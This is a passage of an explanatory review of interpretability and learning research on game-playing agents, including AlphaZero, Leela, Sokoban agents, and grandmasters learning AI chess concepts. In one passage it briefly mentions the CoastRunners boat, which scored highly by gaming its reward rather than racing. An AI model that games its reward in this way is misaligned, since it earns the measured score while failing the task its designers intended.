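AlphaZero learned familiar openings, but in a different way from people. McGrath and colleagues measured how widely it spread its first moves using entropy, −Σ p·log₂ p, where p is the probability of each move. White has 20 possible first moves, and the untrained network gave them roughly equal probability, for an entropy of 4.32 bits. After a million training steps, the entropy in three separate runs had fallen to between 2.76 and 3.02 bits, equivalent to choosing among seven or eight equally likely moves.

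Human players' first moves became more varied over time, whereas AlphaZero began by trying every move and discarded most of them. In recorded games from 1400 to 1800, nearly everyone moved the king's pawn two squares, and the entropy was just 0.33 bits. By the end of the twentieth century, it had risen to 1.87 bits in top-level play, equivalent to between three and four equally likely moves. The early figure rests on only 135 games, and AlphaZero's final figure includes some variety that its designers deliberately added to training, but the two trends are still clearly opposite.

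The Berlin Defence is a reply to a common chess opening called the Ruy Lopez. People long considered it slightly worse for Black, until Kramnik used it successfully at the top level. Some training runs of AlphaZero came to favour it soon after learning the basics of the game, while others settled on the traditional reply.

### Looking ahead without search

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) asked whether the network in the chess program Leela looks ahead when it chooses a move without search. They started with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela's network solved and a much smaller network did not, since these were less likely to be solvable with simple rules of thumb.

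The network has a separate list of activations for each of the 64 squares. For each puzzle, the researchers altered the board slightly, for example by adding a pawn, so that the winning move no longer worked. They then ran the network on the original board but replaced the activations for one square, at one layer, with those from the altered board.

The square where the player's second move would land was unusually important. Replacing its activations at layer 10 lowered the log odds of the winning first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the square where the first move lands, had an average effect of only 0.55.

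They also traced how this information reached the first move. The network has attention heads, which pass information between squares. One head often carried information from the landing square of the later move back to the landing square of the first move. Setting this connection to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than removing the head's other 4,095 connections together.

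A probe predicted the player's move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a network with random weights. The interventions make the evidence much stronger than the probe alone would. The results apply to hard puzzles with one clear best line. In most of these puzzles, the opponent captured the piece that had just moved, and the effects were weaker in the others.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found traces of moves further ahead, up to the seventh (counting each side's turn as one move), but the probe's accuracy there was low. It also found signs that Leela handles more than one continuation. When a position had two winning lines, altering the squares important to one often led Leela to choose the other. The attention head that mattered most in one type of puzzle had little effect in some others, so Leela does not seem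 to use a single look-ahead mechanism everywhere.

### Solutions that disappear before the output

A network can find the right move in an earlier layer and still play a different one. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) applied the final move-choosing stage of the chess network Leela to the activations at each earlier layer, to see what the network would have played if it had stopped there. They collected 8,648 puzzles, nearly half of them ending in checkmate, in which an earlier layer produced the winning move but the full network chose another.

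The look-ahead mechanism was still working in these puzzles, which Leela failed to solve. A probe could read the player's next move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles that Leela solved. But the last layers tended to favour safe moves. The winning line included a sacrifice in 87.3% of the puzzles, and in 68.3% the network played a quiet move instead.

Sandmann and colleagues then changed the activations near the end of the network so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats. The changed network solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had been getting wrong. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change gained 519 solutions and lost 129. Random changes had much less effect.

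This is good evidence that excessive caution was hiding some solutions. It may overstate how many, because the change also let the network solve about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. Puzzles reward aggressive moves, so making the network more aggressive should help even when it has no hidden solution to recover.

Leela learned from games its networks played against themselves, so it did not copy this caution from people. The training objective did not cause the caution either, because the search that Leela's network learns to imitate would have put 93.1% of its effort into the winning move on average in these puzzles. Caution probably worked well in ordinary positions, and the network also applied it in rare ones where a sacrifice wins. A researcher who had found only the look-ahead mechanism would have predicted the wrong move.

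### Plans in a box-pushing game

The most detailed evidence of planning comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which an agent pushes boxes around walls onto targets. Boxes cannot be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied an agent with no world model and no search procedure. But its network had a memory laid out like the board, and it repeated its calculations three times before each action, which probably made planning easier to learn.

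The researchers first guessed what a plan would have to contain. For each square, they trained one probe to predict the direction from which the agent would next enter it, and another to predict the direction the agent would next push a box off it. Either prediction could also be "never". Each probe used only the 32 activations for that square, and both did far better than probes that used the visible board.

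Next the researchers drew the predictions as arrows on the board and watched them change. The arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. These routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time. In some levels, a longer route replaced a short one that had run into an obstacle. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, the arrows became better predictions of what it later did.

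Finally, the researchers tried to change the agent's plan. They built 200 levels in which the agent could walk a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box along either route. They added the concept vector for "never" to squares on the short route and a direction vector at the start of the long route. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route.

| Layer changed | Agent's route, probe vectors | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
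|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random vectors sometimes worked quite well, perhaps because any disturbance on the short route can divert the agent from it. Probe vectors still worked much better, especially at layer 3. During training, the plans became readable at about the time the agent began to solve more levels when given more time to compute.

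Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues worked out much of the mechanism in a similar network in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025). The network's memory has 96 channels, each holding one number per square, and the team found that 59 of them store routes. A high number in a "right" channel means that a box or the agent will move right from that square. Fixed connections extend each route one square at a time. Obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a route and erase it, so another route can take its place. When two routes compete for the same box, the stronger suppresses the weaker.

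Erasing the stored contents of the 59 route channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. Taufeeque and colleagues also used their account of the mechanism to modify the agent, strengthening the route-extending connections by a factor of 1.4. This allowed the agent, which had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, to solve a 40-by-40 level.

Their results also show that probes can be misleading. When they tried to redirect the agent's own movements, changing the route channels directly worked 53.2% of the time, while using probe vectors worked only 20.7%. The probes had given weight to channels that correlated with the plan but did not control it.

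### Familiar ideas and unfamiliar mechanisms

An agent can play unusual moves using familiar concepts if it weights them differently. Suppose two chess players judge a position by adding up material and mobility, but one gives mobility a weight of 0.2 and the other gives it 0.5. They consider a sacrifice that loses one unit of material and gains three of mobility. The first player scores it at −1 + 0.6 = −0.4 and rejects it. The second scores it at −1 + 1.5 = +0.5 and plays it, which the first player finds strange.

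McGrath and colleagues' results are consistent with this view but do not prove it, since they did not connect any particular surprising move to an unusual weight. The experiment by Sandmann and colleagues comes closer, because reducing the weight of a familiar idea, the opponent's threats, changed many of the network's moves from quiet ones to sacrifices.

Ordinary-looking behaviour can also come from an unfamiliar mechanism. The Sokoban agent usually takes the shorter of two routes, as a person would, and its training reward deducts 0.1 for every step. Taufeeque and colleagues found no record of length in the stored routes. Both routes grow at about the same speed, so the shorter one usually connects the box to the target first and suppresses the other. They made the agent take the longer route by interfering with this process. Someone who assumed that the agent compares route lengths would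 not expect this failure.

*Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* studies Leela Zero, an open-source copy of AlphaGo Zero. A single channel near the start of the network was overwhelmingly important for judging ladders, Go's zigzag chases, as if the network had learned a human rule. But an expert player who commented on the work suspects that Leela Zero relies on many rules of thumb that nearly always work, instead of a general method for counting a group's remaining free points. He pointed to positions where it fails to detect that a large group is about to be captured.

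### Concepts as directions

Linear probes rely on the assumption that a network stores a concept as a direction. If a concept is true when exactly one of two activations is on, no weighted sum of the two can separate the true cases from the false ones, so a linear probe would miss the concept even though the network represents it. A more flexible probe could find it, but would also be more capable of computing the answer itself instead of reading it from the network.

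McGrath and colleagues found that information about threats was easiest to read in AlphaZero's early layers and much harder to read in later ones. The network may have used the information and then discarded it, or kept it in a form that a linear probe can't read.

Probes also find only the concepts that people think to label. Finding many human concepts in AlphaZero therefore does not show how much of its play they explain. McGrath and colleagues tried a method that needs no labels, which broke each layer's activity into 36 recurring patterns. They recognised some, such as one for the squares that the opponent's pieces could reach, but could not explain most of those in the later layers. Taufeeque and colleagues studied a network that plays a much simpler game and still could not interpret 21 of its 96 channels. Schut and colleagues searched AlphaZero for concepts absent from human games.

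The choice of positions adds to the bias. McGrath and colleagues tested their probes on positions from human games, where human concepts are likely to be useful. AlphaZero's own games may more often reach positions that those concepts describe badly.

### Robot policies

Researchers have begun to use the same methods on vision-language-action models for controlling robots. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), Häon, Stocking and colleagues changed the behaviour of two such models by altering their internal activity, without retraining them. They did this with one model in simulation and with the other on a physical robot arm.

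*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) gives an example from robotics of the gap between containing information and using it. Probes could read the link between the instruction and the scene more than 99% of the time, but the models still had faults, which the researchers traced to the later stages that produce movement. *RoboIRS* (2026) describes a method for adjusting a trained policy's internal activity while it runs, so that the policy can recover when a task changes in unfamiliar ways.

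This work is weaker evidence about non-human strategies than the chess and Sokoban studies, because such models usually learn by copying demonstrations. A more direct test would use the simulated robot that switched from lifting a can to pushing it after reinforcement learning. Researchers could look for a concept vector for pushing in its network before and after that training. If the vector was present before, reinforcement learning may only have made an existing movement more likely.

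## Whether people can learn machine strategies

Poker players adopted Libratus's overbets, and professional Go players made better moves after strong programs became available, so people can evidently learn something from machines. Neither case shows how much they could learn, because players picked up whichever ideas they happened to notice and like. In an experiment, researchers can choose the strategies and measure how people play before and after seeing them.

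### Finding a concept without a name for it

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched AlphaZero's chess network for ideas absent from human games, then tried to teach them to four grandmasters. They used AlphaZero's preferences in place of human labels, whereas McGrath and colleagues had started from a list of human concepts.

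AlphaZero's tree search explores many lines of play and settles on one. If an idea lies behind that choice, the activations that represent it should be stronger along the chosen line than along a rejected one. The researchers looked for the simplest concept vector v that fits this pattern:

minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v·zₜ⁺ ≥ v·zₜ⁻ for every t up to T

Here zₜ⁺ is the list of activations at one layer after t moves of the chosen line, zₜ⁻ is the corresponding list for the rejected line, and T is the number of moves compared. ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of v. Keeping it small pushes most entries to zero, so the concept depends on few activations. An all-zero vector would satisfy these conditions, so a working version also needs a minimum margin between the two lines.

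Suppose a layer had three activations, with values (0.9, 0.4, 0.2) after the chosen move and (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) after the rejected one. For a margin of 1, the smallest vector is (1.67, 0, 0). Only its first entry is nonzero, because the two moves differ most in the first activation. That difference could easily be a coincidence in one position. To make this less likely, Schut and colleagues compared the lines at every move and added rejected lines that branch off later. They also reversed the inequality to find plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece. They ignored pairs of lines that AlphaZero rated about equally.

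To find ideas that AlphaZero had learned late, researchers used positions in which two strong versions of it preferred different moves. The versions were 75 rating points apart, so the stronger should score about 61% against the weaker.

### Filtering for ideas that are teachable and new

This search produces many vectors, including some for familiar ideas and others for patterns that fit only one position. To filter them, the researchers first tested whether a weaker network could learn each concept from examples. This student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished version in fewer than 20% of the concept's test positions. The researchers trained the student to match the finished version's move probabilities on one set of positions, then tested it on others.

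Students taught with a concept's positions improved more on that concept than students taught with random positions from AlphaZero's games. After 50 passes through a small set of examples, the students taught the concept reached a level on it that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play. They also improved more than the other students on random positions, so part of what they learned was probably general chess skill.

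This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates, which Schut and colleagues attribute to the requirement that the student start below 20% agreement. Many candidates may have failed because earlier versions of AlphaZero already played those moves, so the result doesn't show that 97.6% of its ideas can't be taught.

The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers ran positions from grandmasters' games and from AlphaZero's games through the network, and for each set found the main directions in which the activations varied. A concept's novelty score was

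(error in rebuilding v from k human-game directions) − (error in rebuilding v from k AlphaZero-game directions)

The researchers kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games gave the smaller error for every k they tried. This removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first filter. Out of 10,000 candidates, about 240 would pass the first filter and 175 would pass both. The test probably favours novelty, since the vectors came from AlphaZero's games.

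Schut and colleagues also looked for more general evidence that AlphaZero's games contain something human games lack. Using 17,184 positions, they compared the network's activations for the two kinds of games by measuring their rank, the number of independent directions they cover. At layer 19, the rank was 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for human games. At layer 23, which feeds the choice of move, the ranks were 6,771 and 6,544. The raw board descriptions had a lower rank for AlphaZero's games (728) than for human games (730), so the researchers concluded that more varied positions did not explain the difference.

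The ranks at layer 19 imply that AlphaZero's games covered at least 412 directions that the human games did not. They don't show how much the two sets overlap. Human games could also cover directions missing from AlphaZero's, and the layer's 16,384 dimensions are enough for two sets of these sizes to share no directions. A direction also need not correspond to an idea, and many may have no use in choosing a move. AlphaZero's network trained on its own games, so it may simply represent that kind of position in more detail. The comparison gave the researchers a reason to search these layers, but it is weak evidence that the layers contain superhuman knowledge.

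### A detour with a bishop

The surviving concepts had no names or descriptions, so Schut and colleagues taught them through chess puzzles. Each puzzle was a position where AlphaZero's preferred line fitted the concept vector, and the solution was AlphaZero's move.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved White's bishop to e3, following the usual advice to develop pieces and control the centre. AlphaZero moved it to g5 instead. Black then drives the bishop away by advancing a pawn to h6, and the bishop retreats to e3. The only difference from the grandmaster's position is that Black's pawn is now on h6.

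Black castles and, after some exchanges in the centre, moves a knight so that the bishop behind it attacks White's queen. White gives up the queen for the knight and bishop, which by the usual count is 9 points for 6. White then continues developing pieces rather than attacking immediately. According to Schut and colleagues, White stands better because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king exposed. If Black had not moved that pawn, White would be losing.

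Chess players already know how to provoke a weakness and how to sacrifice a queen, but the combination surprised the grandmaster, particularly because the sacrifice takes so long to bring an advantage. In another puzzle for the same concept, White makes a quiet queen move, preparing to give up a pawn in front of White's own king. Schut and colleagues concede that it isn't obvious what the two puzzles have in common. They found statistical links between the concept and two familiar ones, control of space and recapturing pieces, but these links are far from enough to define it.

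### Four world champions

The four grandmasters were all current or former world champions. Each first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers assigned puzzles to the first and last stages at random and never told the players which puzzles shared a concept. They reported 36 to 48 puzzles per player, which seems to count the first set twice, because the scored puzzles total between 24 and 31.

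| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

Schut and colleagues report that the fourth player gained 6 percentage points, which would fit 7 of 16 (44%) better than the 7 of 15 in their published results.

Together, the players solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying AlphaZero's lines and 24 of 51 afterwards. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and did worse on 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because the usual formula gives at least 0.32 for those counts and a net gain of 11 puzzles. Even with the larger figure, chance alone would produce a gain this big only about 2% of the time.

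The main problem is therefore the lack of a comparison group, rather than chance. Without one, the study can't separate learning the concepts from getting used to the test. After seeing a dozen solutions, a strong player might realise that the natural move is usually wrong and start looking for unusual ones. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but argue that world champions look for unobvious moves anyway. They had already used a suitable control with the student networks, training some of them on random positions. Similarly, a second group of grandmasters could have studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles before taking the same final test.

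Answers also counted as correct only if they matched AlphaZero's. AlphaZero is much stronger than any person, so agreeing with it is usually a good sign, but a player who chose a different move of nearly equal value scored nothing. Measuring how much each move reduced the chance of winning, as Shin and colleagues did for professional Go, would have given such moves partial credit. A different chess program could have judged the moves. The study also didn't test whether the grandmasters used these ideas in later games.

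Their comments suggest that they followed the ideas once they saw them. They called the moves "clever" and "something new", and one described a solution as a "very nice idea which is hard to spot". The scores on new puzzles are better evidence of learning, because a player can admire one solution without being able to find the next.

### Passing a strategy from person to person

Brinkmann and colleagues tested a much simpler strategy on many more people. They used the network game described at the start, in which a player must accept early losses to reach the largest gains. The 1,155 participants played in 30 groups, each with five generations of eight players. In 15 groups, three of the eight first-generation players were trained machines. The other 15 groups contained only people.

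From the second generation on, players practised on two networks and then saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation. They picked one of the five to learn from. They knew that some might be machines, but not which ones. On each of four networks, they watched that player's moves, repeated them, and then tried the network themselves. Afterwards they solved four new networks, and their solutions served as demonstrations for the next generation. Part of their bonus depended on how well the players who learned from them did.

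In 9 of the 15 groups that began with machines, the loss-first strategy survived to the last generation, whose members had learned only from other people. In the human-only groups, only one player discovered the strategy, in the fourth generation, and four others then learned it.

People chose to learn from machines without knowing they were machines. About 87% of all learners chose the highest scorer available, and 90% of the first generation of learners chose a machine. By the end, in the groups that had started with machines, every learner's chain of teachers led back to a machine.

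The benefit shrank over time. The first learners averaged about 1,887 points in the groups with machines and 1,482 in the human-only groups. In the last generation, the averages were 1,815 and 1,586. The human-only groups improved without finding the better strategy, probably by getting better at the greedy one.

A group counted as preserving the strategy if its best player in every generation averaged more than 2,000 points, so one successful learner out of eight was enough. When players wrote down their approach to the game, about 40% of learners in the groups with machines described taking losses on purpose, compared with 2% in the human-only groups. One wrote "Take a loss for the first three moves". Another player, who still avoided losses, wrote that "picking the negative point options makes no sense, after all".

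A group can keep a strategy that most of its members fail to learn. If each of eight learners independently had a 40% chance of learning it, all eight would fail only 1.7% of the time, compared with 43% of the time if each had a 10% chance. The real groups lost the strategy more often than 1.7% of the time. One likely reason is that each learner could choose from only five of the eight previous players, so when few people knew the strategy, some learners had no chance to copy it.

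This experiment avoids two weaknesses of the chess study by including a comparison group and scoring people by points instead of agreement with the machine. But its strategy fits into one sentence, so the experiment's success is weak evidence that people could learn something as intricate as AlphaZero's queen sacrifice.

### Hard to find, easy to copy, visibly better

Brinkmann and colleagues propose that a machine's discovery changes what people do only if people are unlikely to find the strategy themselves, can learn it and pass it on, and can see that it works better. The researchers needed ten rounds of pilot studies to design a game that met all three conditions.

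In the first pilot, people saw the whole network at once. They didn't find the loss-first strategy on their own or repeat it after a demonstration. In the next pilot, the researchers also explained the strategy in writing, but only 4 of 10 people could carry it out or describe it. When the researchers simplified the game, most people learned the strategy from a demonstration, but some found it without one by working backwards from the large gains. The researchers then hid the parts of the network that a player hadn't visited, which made working backwards impossible.

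People also struggled to learn the strategy in the time available when it required a precise number of large losses. In the final game, they only had to take a loss whenever one was available. In one late pilot, only 7 of 20 people learned the strategy, and some were confused by networks where accepting losses wasn't worthwhile. After the researchers removed those networks, 9 of 20 people copied the strategy without error. Most of these pilots involved only 10 or 20 people, and the researchers often changed several things at once, so it's unclear how much each change helped.

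In the simulation described earlier, Brinkmann and colleagues also tracked how strategies spread over 20 generations of 20 simulated learners. The population didn't keep strategies that learners usually failed to copy, however well the machines explored. Strategies also spread poorly when scores were so noisy that learners couldn't tell who was doing well.

The third condition is easy to meet in the network game, where everyone sees an average score. It is much harder to meet in chess or Go, where one unusual move may only slightly improve the chance of winning a game that lasts for hours, so players have to rely on a program's evaluation or on results from a great many games.

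### What would count as beyond human understanding

If people can learn a machine's strategy and use it in new situations, the machine's advantage was in finding a strategy that people could understand but had not been using. This is clearly true of the loss-first strategy. It is probably true of AlphaZero's chess concepts, though the lack of a comparison group leaves some doubt.

These successes can't show what proportion of machine strategies people could learn. Schut and colleagues discarded concepts that failed to teach a weaker network, and considered only concepts that a simple vector can represent. Brinkmann and colleagues adjusted their game until people could learn the strategy. Both approaches are reasonable for showing that such learning is possible, but they exclude the strategies that people would most likely fail to learn.

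Failure to learn is harder to interpret than success. The grandmasters made no progress on five of the 13 concepts, but this doesn't show that those concepts were beyond them. Suppose that studying a concept raised a player's chance of solving each puzzle from 25% to 50%. With four puzzles before and four after, the player would still show no improvement about 34% of the time. Across 13 concepts, about four or five apparent failures would be expected even if the players had learned every concept equally well. The teaching method may also matter, since people who failed in the early pilots of the network game might have succeeded with better teaching.

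Unfamiliar activity inside a network doesn't show that people can't learn its strategies either. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a network that plays at grandmaster level. They could read human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy from its early layers but only 50% to 65% from its deeper layers, which they describe as drifting towards "alien representations". That may be true of how the network stores information, but a person could still understand the resulting moves in ordinary chess terms, just as people learn openings from other players without knowing what happens in their brains.

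Better evidence that people cannot learn a machine strategy would start with one that has been shown to work and that a weaker network can learn from examples, which would show that the examples contain enough information. People would then have to fail to learn it despite plenty of time and several teaching methods. Schut and colleagues suggest letting players try their own moves against AlphaZero and see its replies, to help them learn why their preferred plans fail. The same people should be able to learn human strategies of similar complexity with the same teaching. Otherwise, they might have failed because the material was long rather than because it came from a machine.

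Such a test would also have to separate understanding from calculation. A player may grasp why a sacrifice works and still be unable to check 12 moves of variations in the time allowed. If the player can use the idea with help from a program that calculates variations but doesn't recommend moves, the obstacle was calculation. If the player still can't tell when the idea applies, that would be better evidence of a gap in understanding. Even then, the result would apply only to the people and teaching methods tested, since someone might later find a clearer explanation.

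People can also learn a strategy without understanding it. In the network game, a player who takes every available loss will do well without knowing why. Brinkmann and colleagues' experiment couldn't distinguish such a player from one who understands the strategy, because they had removed the networks where taking every loss does worse than playing greedily. Putting some of those networks back would show which players know when to stop taking losses. An equivalent test in chess would give a grandmaster the queen sacrifice position twice, once with Black's pawn on h6 and once with it still on its starting square, and check whether the player sacrifices the queen only in the first.

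## Whether designers can predict what training will produce

Before training an agent, designers can try to predict how well it will do, what kind of strategy it will use, and which actions it will take. A chess programmer may be nearly certain that a larger network will beat a smaller one without knowing which openings it will prefer, let alone what it will play on move 20.

### Expecting a win without foreseeing the moves

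In *Expected Creative Surprises* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines playing chess against the former world champion Garry Kasparov. If Yudkowsky, a weak player, could predict all of Kasparov's moves, he could play those moves himself and would be at least as strong. He can't predict the moves, but he can confidently predict that Kasparov will win.

Yudkowsky then imagines a second opponent, a computer that picks each move at random, using the probabilities he would assign to Kasparov's legal moves in that position. His prediction of the next move is the same for both opponents, but he would easily beat the computer and probably lose to Kasparov. A move he rated very unlikely has the same surprise in bits whichever opponent makes it. It is probably a blunder if the computer makes it, but if Kasparov does, he has probably seen something that Yudkowsky missed.

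Predicting the win depends on knowing the player's goal and trusting the player's ability. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky describes a friend driving him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. Yudkowsky can't predict the turns, but he expects to arrive. One reader objected that this is unremarkable, since a thermostat set to 20°C keeps a room at that temperature even though nobody can say when the heating will come on. The objection is fair, and it extends the argument to any system that adjusts its actions to reach a result.

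Designers of a new agent know less than Kasparov's opponent does, because the agent has no record of winning. They do know the reward, so they can expect an agent to earn a high one if training succeeds. But they can expect it to do the task well only if the reward measures how well the task is done. Someone who knew how CoastRunners awards points could have predicted a high score for the boat, but would have been wrong to expect it to race well.

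Chess ratings put a number on how well a player should do. In the Elo system, a player rated r₁ has an expected score against a player rated r₂ of

E = 1/(1 + 10^((r₂ − r₁)/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5. An advantage of 400 points gives 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91. That could mean 91 wins and 9 losses in 100 games, or 82 wins and 18 draws. The formula contains nothing about moves, so two agents with the same rating may play in completely different styles.

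Individual moves are often easier to predict than the Kasparov example suggests. AlphaGo Zero's network, without search, agreed with professionals about half the time, so a professional who guessed its choices would often be right. Anyone with a copy of a trained policy can also run it to see the probability of each action. The next action is still uncertain if the agent chooses at random, as agents do in Stratego to conceal information.

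Designers can also rule some actions out. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, points out that a novice can't imagine everything a chess program might do on the board, but knows it won't knock the board over, because the program can choose only legal moves. The designers of the hide-and-seek game, however, didn't know that an agent could ride a box across the floor, so any list they made of possible strategies would have been incomplete.

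### Forecasting strength from smaller agents

Designers can forecast an agent's strength by training smaller agents first. In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) used AlphaZero's training method on Connect Four and Pentago, a board game in which players rotate a quarter of the board each turn and try to line up five pieces. They varied the width of the network's hidden layers from 4 to 256 units and repeated each training run six times. They calculated Elo ratings from matches among 1,326 Connect Four agents and 714 Pentago agents.

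When training was long enough, the expected score of agent i against agent j was close to

E = 1/(1 + (Nⱼ/Nᵢ)^α)

where N is the number of adjustable numbers in each network. The exponent α was 0.88 for Connect Four and 0.87 for Pentago. A network twice as large as its opponent therefore has an expected score of about 0.65, and one ten times as large about 0.88. The same formula worked for the amount of computation in training, with an exponent of 0.55 in both games, provided that each agent had the best network size for its budget. Ten times the computation gives an expected score of about 0.78.

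Together, the two results show how large a network to build for a given amount of computation. Strength grows as N^0.88 with network size N and as C^0.55 with computation C, so the best size grows as C^(0.55/0.88), or about C^0.62. A designer with ten times the computation should use a network about four times as large. The best agents in both games followed this pattern closely.

The trend stops when agents approach perfect play, since they can't improve further. It also varies between games. Neumann and Gros calculated an exponent of about 1.3 for computation from another researcher's experiments with the board game Hex, and they don't know why it is so much higher. The cause could be the game or the design of the network. A designer therefore has to measure the exponent again for each new game. Even an accurate forecast of an agent's strength doesn't predict its style of play.

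Neumann and Gros tested their networks on positions from a program that plays the game perfectly or almost perfectly. The size of the networks' errors on these positions was a poor predictor of how their playing strength would grow.

Comparisons between training methods can be misleading too. *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms* (2026) reports that the method that does best with a small amount of experience does not necessarily do best with a large amount. A designer who chooses a method from short experiments may therefore choose the wrong one for a long run.

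Work on language models comes closer to predicting the trained network itself. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that uses the early part of a training run to estimate how much the network's adjustable numbers will have changed by the end. In tests on 13 models and 10 training algorithms, it kept more than 96% of the reasoning performance and made training up to 2.5 times faster. Designers can't use the method to predict the result before training starts, because it needs the early part of the run. The estimated network might also act differently from the fully trained one in ways that reasoning scores don't measure.

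### The same training, run again

Training involves chance. A random seed is a number that determines the network's starting values and later random choices, so repeating a run with a new seed shows how much the result depends on chance.

When McGrath and colleagues repeated their study of human chess concepts on a second AlphaZero training run, the concepts became readable in much the same way as in the first. But the runs settled on different replies to the Ruy Lopez, as described earlier. A designer who had seen one run could have predicted that the next would learn about king safety, but not which reply it would play.

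When two replies to a move are equally good, the reward does little to favor either one. Early luck probably matters, because if one reply happens to win a few more games, the network plays it more often and learns to handle the resulting positions better. Strategies that are much better than the alternatives should recur more reliably across training runs.

A designer who trains only a few agents can easily miss a strategy that training sometimes produces. If the strategy appears in 20% of runs, there is a 41% chance that it won't appear in any of four runs. Repeating training with different random seeds also doesn't show what would happen in a different environment. In hide-and-seek, for example, the stages that appeared depended on the arena and the number of players.

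An experiment with a language model shows how far training runs can diverge when the reward gives little direction. *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) trained the small model Qwen3.5-2B 60 times from the same starting network, with the same prompts in the same order. After each answer, the model rated itself from 0 to 9 and received that number as its reward. All 60 runs ended somewhat differently; for example, one model claimed human-like feelings and another produced strings of hyphenated words.

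Zhong calls this a toy project, and it is an extreme case because the model that gave the ratings was also changing. In chess, a win always means the same thing, so results should vary less between runs.

Comparing strategies across runs requires analysing the agents' behaviour as well as their rewards. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) trained agents to find food in simulated landscapes. They needed methods from neuroscience to uncover how the agents explored, remembered patches of food and planned ahead, which rewards alone would not have shown. These behaviours resembled those of foraging insects and rodents.

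### Ten chess players in one network

Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023), in *Diversifying AI*, deliberately trained AlphaZero to play in several different ways. A single network acted as ten players, with an extra input to tell it which player it was. Player 0 trained only to win. The other nine also received a reward for reaching positions unlike those of their teammates:

r = (1 − (d/ℓ)³)·φ·(ψᵢ − ψⱼ)

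Here φ describes the board after a move, mainly where the pieces stand. ψᵢ is the average of these descriptions over player i's games, ψⱼ is the average for the teammate most like player i, and d is the distance between the two averages. When d is less than ℓ, player i is rewarded for reaching positions more typical of its own games than of its teammate's. The reward is zero when d equals ℓ. When d is greater than ℓ, the reward changes sign and favors positions more typical of the teammate's games, which makes the two players more alike again.

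The designers could therefore choose roughly how much the players should differ, but not in what way. One player tended to move its knight's pawn to make room for a bishop at the side of the board. Another castled later than the rest and occasionally on the queen's side. The designers hadn't written either habit into the reward.

The amount of search also affected how much the players differed. In 3,233 opening positions, the team chose an average of 1.26 different moves per position when each player considered one continuation, 2.45 with 400, and 1.65 with 100,000. Zahavy and colleagues suggest that there may be fewer good ways to play at a very high level. The players may instead have differed most at 400 continuations because they had trained with that number. If the first explanation is right, stronger agents may be easier to predict in some positions.

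Zahavy and colleagues also looked at the team's choices in eight popular openings. Every move was one that grandmasters play, although a few were rare. Agents can therefore be hard to predict because they differ from one another, even when they do only what people already do.

The differences helped with puzzles that ordinary chess programs fail to solve. A version of AlphaZero with a smaller training budget solved 11.76% of the Challenge set and 3.64% of the Penrose set, which includes fortresses, positions where the weaker side can hold a draw by keeping the opponent out. When the researchers let it practise from these positions without giving it the answers, it solved 76.47% and 96.23%. The network could therefore learn most of the solutions, but normal self-play had given it too little relevant practice.

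The varied team received no such practice. Each player searched for a solution, and a rule based on the search results determined which player's answer was used. The table shows how many more puzzles the team solved than player 0 did alone.

| Puzzle set | Smaller training budget, 5 players | Full training budget, 10 players |
|---|---|---|
| STS | 0.86% | 0.39% |
| Challenge | 2.22% | 0% |
| Penrose | 2.94% | −0.61% |
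| Hard Talkchess | 11.06% | 9.16% |
| Lichess | 7.34% | 1.67% |

Most of the gains are small, and the full-budget gains come from a single training run. Player 0 was already about as good as ordinary AlphaZero, or better, on most of the sets. The team solved more puzzles when a correct answer from any player counted, but the rule didn't always pick a correct answer when one of the players had found it.

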